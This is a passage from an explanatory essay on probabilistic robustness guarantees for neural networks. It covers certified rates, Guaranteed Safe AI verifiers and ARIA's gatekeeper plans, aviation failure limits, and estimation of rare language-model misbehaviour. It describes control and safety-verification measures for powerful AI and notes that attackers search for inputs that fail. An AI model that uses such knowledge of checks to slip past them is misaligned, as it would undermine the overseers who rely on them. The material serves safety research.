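*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) objects that worst-case definitions ignore whether real-world processes are likely to generate the harmful inputs. For settings without an attacker, it proposes a probabilistic property defined over all inputs instead of around chosen ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that training against the worst case is "overly conservative" and that finding the worst perturbation is a hard optimization problem. It points to control theory, where engineers often require a property to hold with high probability instead of always.

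Allowing a few exceptions can make a certificate considerably stronger. *PROVEN* (2018) adapts worst-case methods to random perturbations with almost no extra computation. At 99.99% confidence, it raised certified robustness by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones.

The remaining 0.01% may be enough for an attacker, since in a region of 2⁹⁶ inputs it amounts to about 8 × 10²⁴ inputs. The probability also depends on the assumed distribution of perturbations, which the analyst may not know. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a conservative estimate of the risk when the distribution is unknown.

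Much of the disagreement arises because people have different threats in mind. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause violations, so a rate is the right measure for it, and a worst-case requirement could reject a serviceable network. But if outsiders can choose the inputs, as with a spam filter or a public chatbot, a low probability of random failure offers little assurance, because they can search for inputs that fail.

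### Bounds in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves how well the system meets the specification. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold relative to the world model. A proof that the probability is zero also qualifies.

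An exact violation count can meet the standard of level 9. Its weakness is the world model, which is usually a uniform distribution over one region, and a better counter would not improve that model.

Critics raise the same problem for the whole approach, that a guarantee about a model is not a guarantee about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. The condition D(x) ≤ M · U(x) is a statement of this kind. It can be true even if nobody knows D, but it is useless if M is too large. A commenter there expects such approximations to be uninformative in general and calls the claim that informative ones are feasible "risible".

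Another disagreement is about whether the approach promises zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe says it doesn't, and that the aim is a quantifiable bound. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) looks for cautious bounds on the probability of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown.

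The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Ammann's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, still includes specifications that put an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing. But Ammann thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists the strand meant to build a general-purpose workflow as cancelled.

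### Failure rates in aviation

Aviation regulators already limit failure rates, with lower limits for more serious failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the European limits for one category of vertical take-off aircraft as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and one minor failure per thousand.

These limits account for repeated use. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, defines "extremely improbable" failures as those that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 6% chance of at least one such failure.

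Suppose a network on board labels ten images per second and any wrong label is catastrophic. It labels 36,000 images per hour, so the limit allows a failure probability of about 3 × 10^(−14) per image. If the images in use are spread evenly over 2^40 possibilities, as before, the limit allows only 0.03 violations in the whole input space, so the count must be zero.

Engineers normally avoid such strict demands on a single component by adding a second one. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail with probability 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². But two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs. Counting the inputs on which both fail would test whether their failures are independent, at least for inputs drawn uniformly.

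Aviation's rates do not cover attackers. In the definitions that Sassofia (2023) lists, an external "event" includes gusts and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. Regulators also waive general probability requirements where nobody can determine the probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, exempts certain evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. The regulator instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. That seems a sensible precedent for networks whose input distribution nobody can specify.

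### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are far too large for the counting tools, so researchers estimate their rare failures by other means. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimate how often a model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) over a given distribution of prompts, when this happens too rarely for ordinary sampling to measure.

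*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares estimators on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Methods that search for prompts that trigger a given token often find none and return an estimate of zero, which, unlike an exact count of zero, does not show that no such prompts exist.

Another method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the activations and is less biased. The older method can still score better when underestimates are penalized heavily, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic risks.

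Other researchers focus on getting the input distribution right. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses samples of real traffic to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that this approach loses resolution for very rare events. Its own method specifies a reference distribution of prompts and moves towards severe behaviour in stages, as multilevel splitting does.

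Extrapolating from milder cases is risky. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts made by giving each test prompt a risk score and extending the trend of the highest scores to the much larger number of prompts in deployment. On a set of toxic prompts, the forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models tested. The paper therefore proposes training models so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

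The traffic-based estimates use far more realistic inputs than NPAQ's counts, but they come without a comparable guarantee on the error.

### Where a counted rate is evidence today

A counted violation rate can support a safety argument for a small, low-precision network if the variation in its inputs comes from a known random process, occasional failures are tolerable, and no attacker controls the inputs. A binarized classifier in a cheap sensor with random bit errors could meet these conditions. Large vision networks and language models are too large for this method. For a component whose failure would be catastrophic, or one that attackers can reach, the useful result is a count of zero violations over a region that covers the possible inputs.

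The two networks for detecting Parkinson's disease show what a count above zero can guarantee. If measurement error makes all 1,089 voice readings in the first patient's region equally likely, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 1.1% for network A and 25% for network B. If some readings can be up to four times as likely as under the uniform distribution, the chance is at most 4.4% for A and 100% for B. The bound for B guarantees nothing, but a doctor could weigh the bound for A against the cost of a second test.
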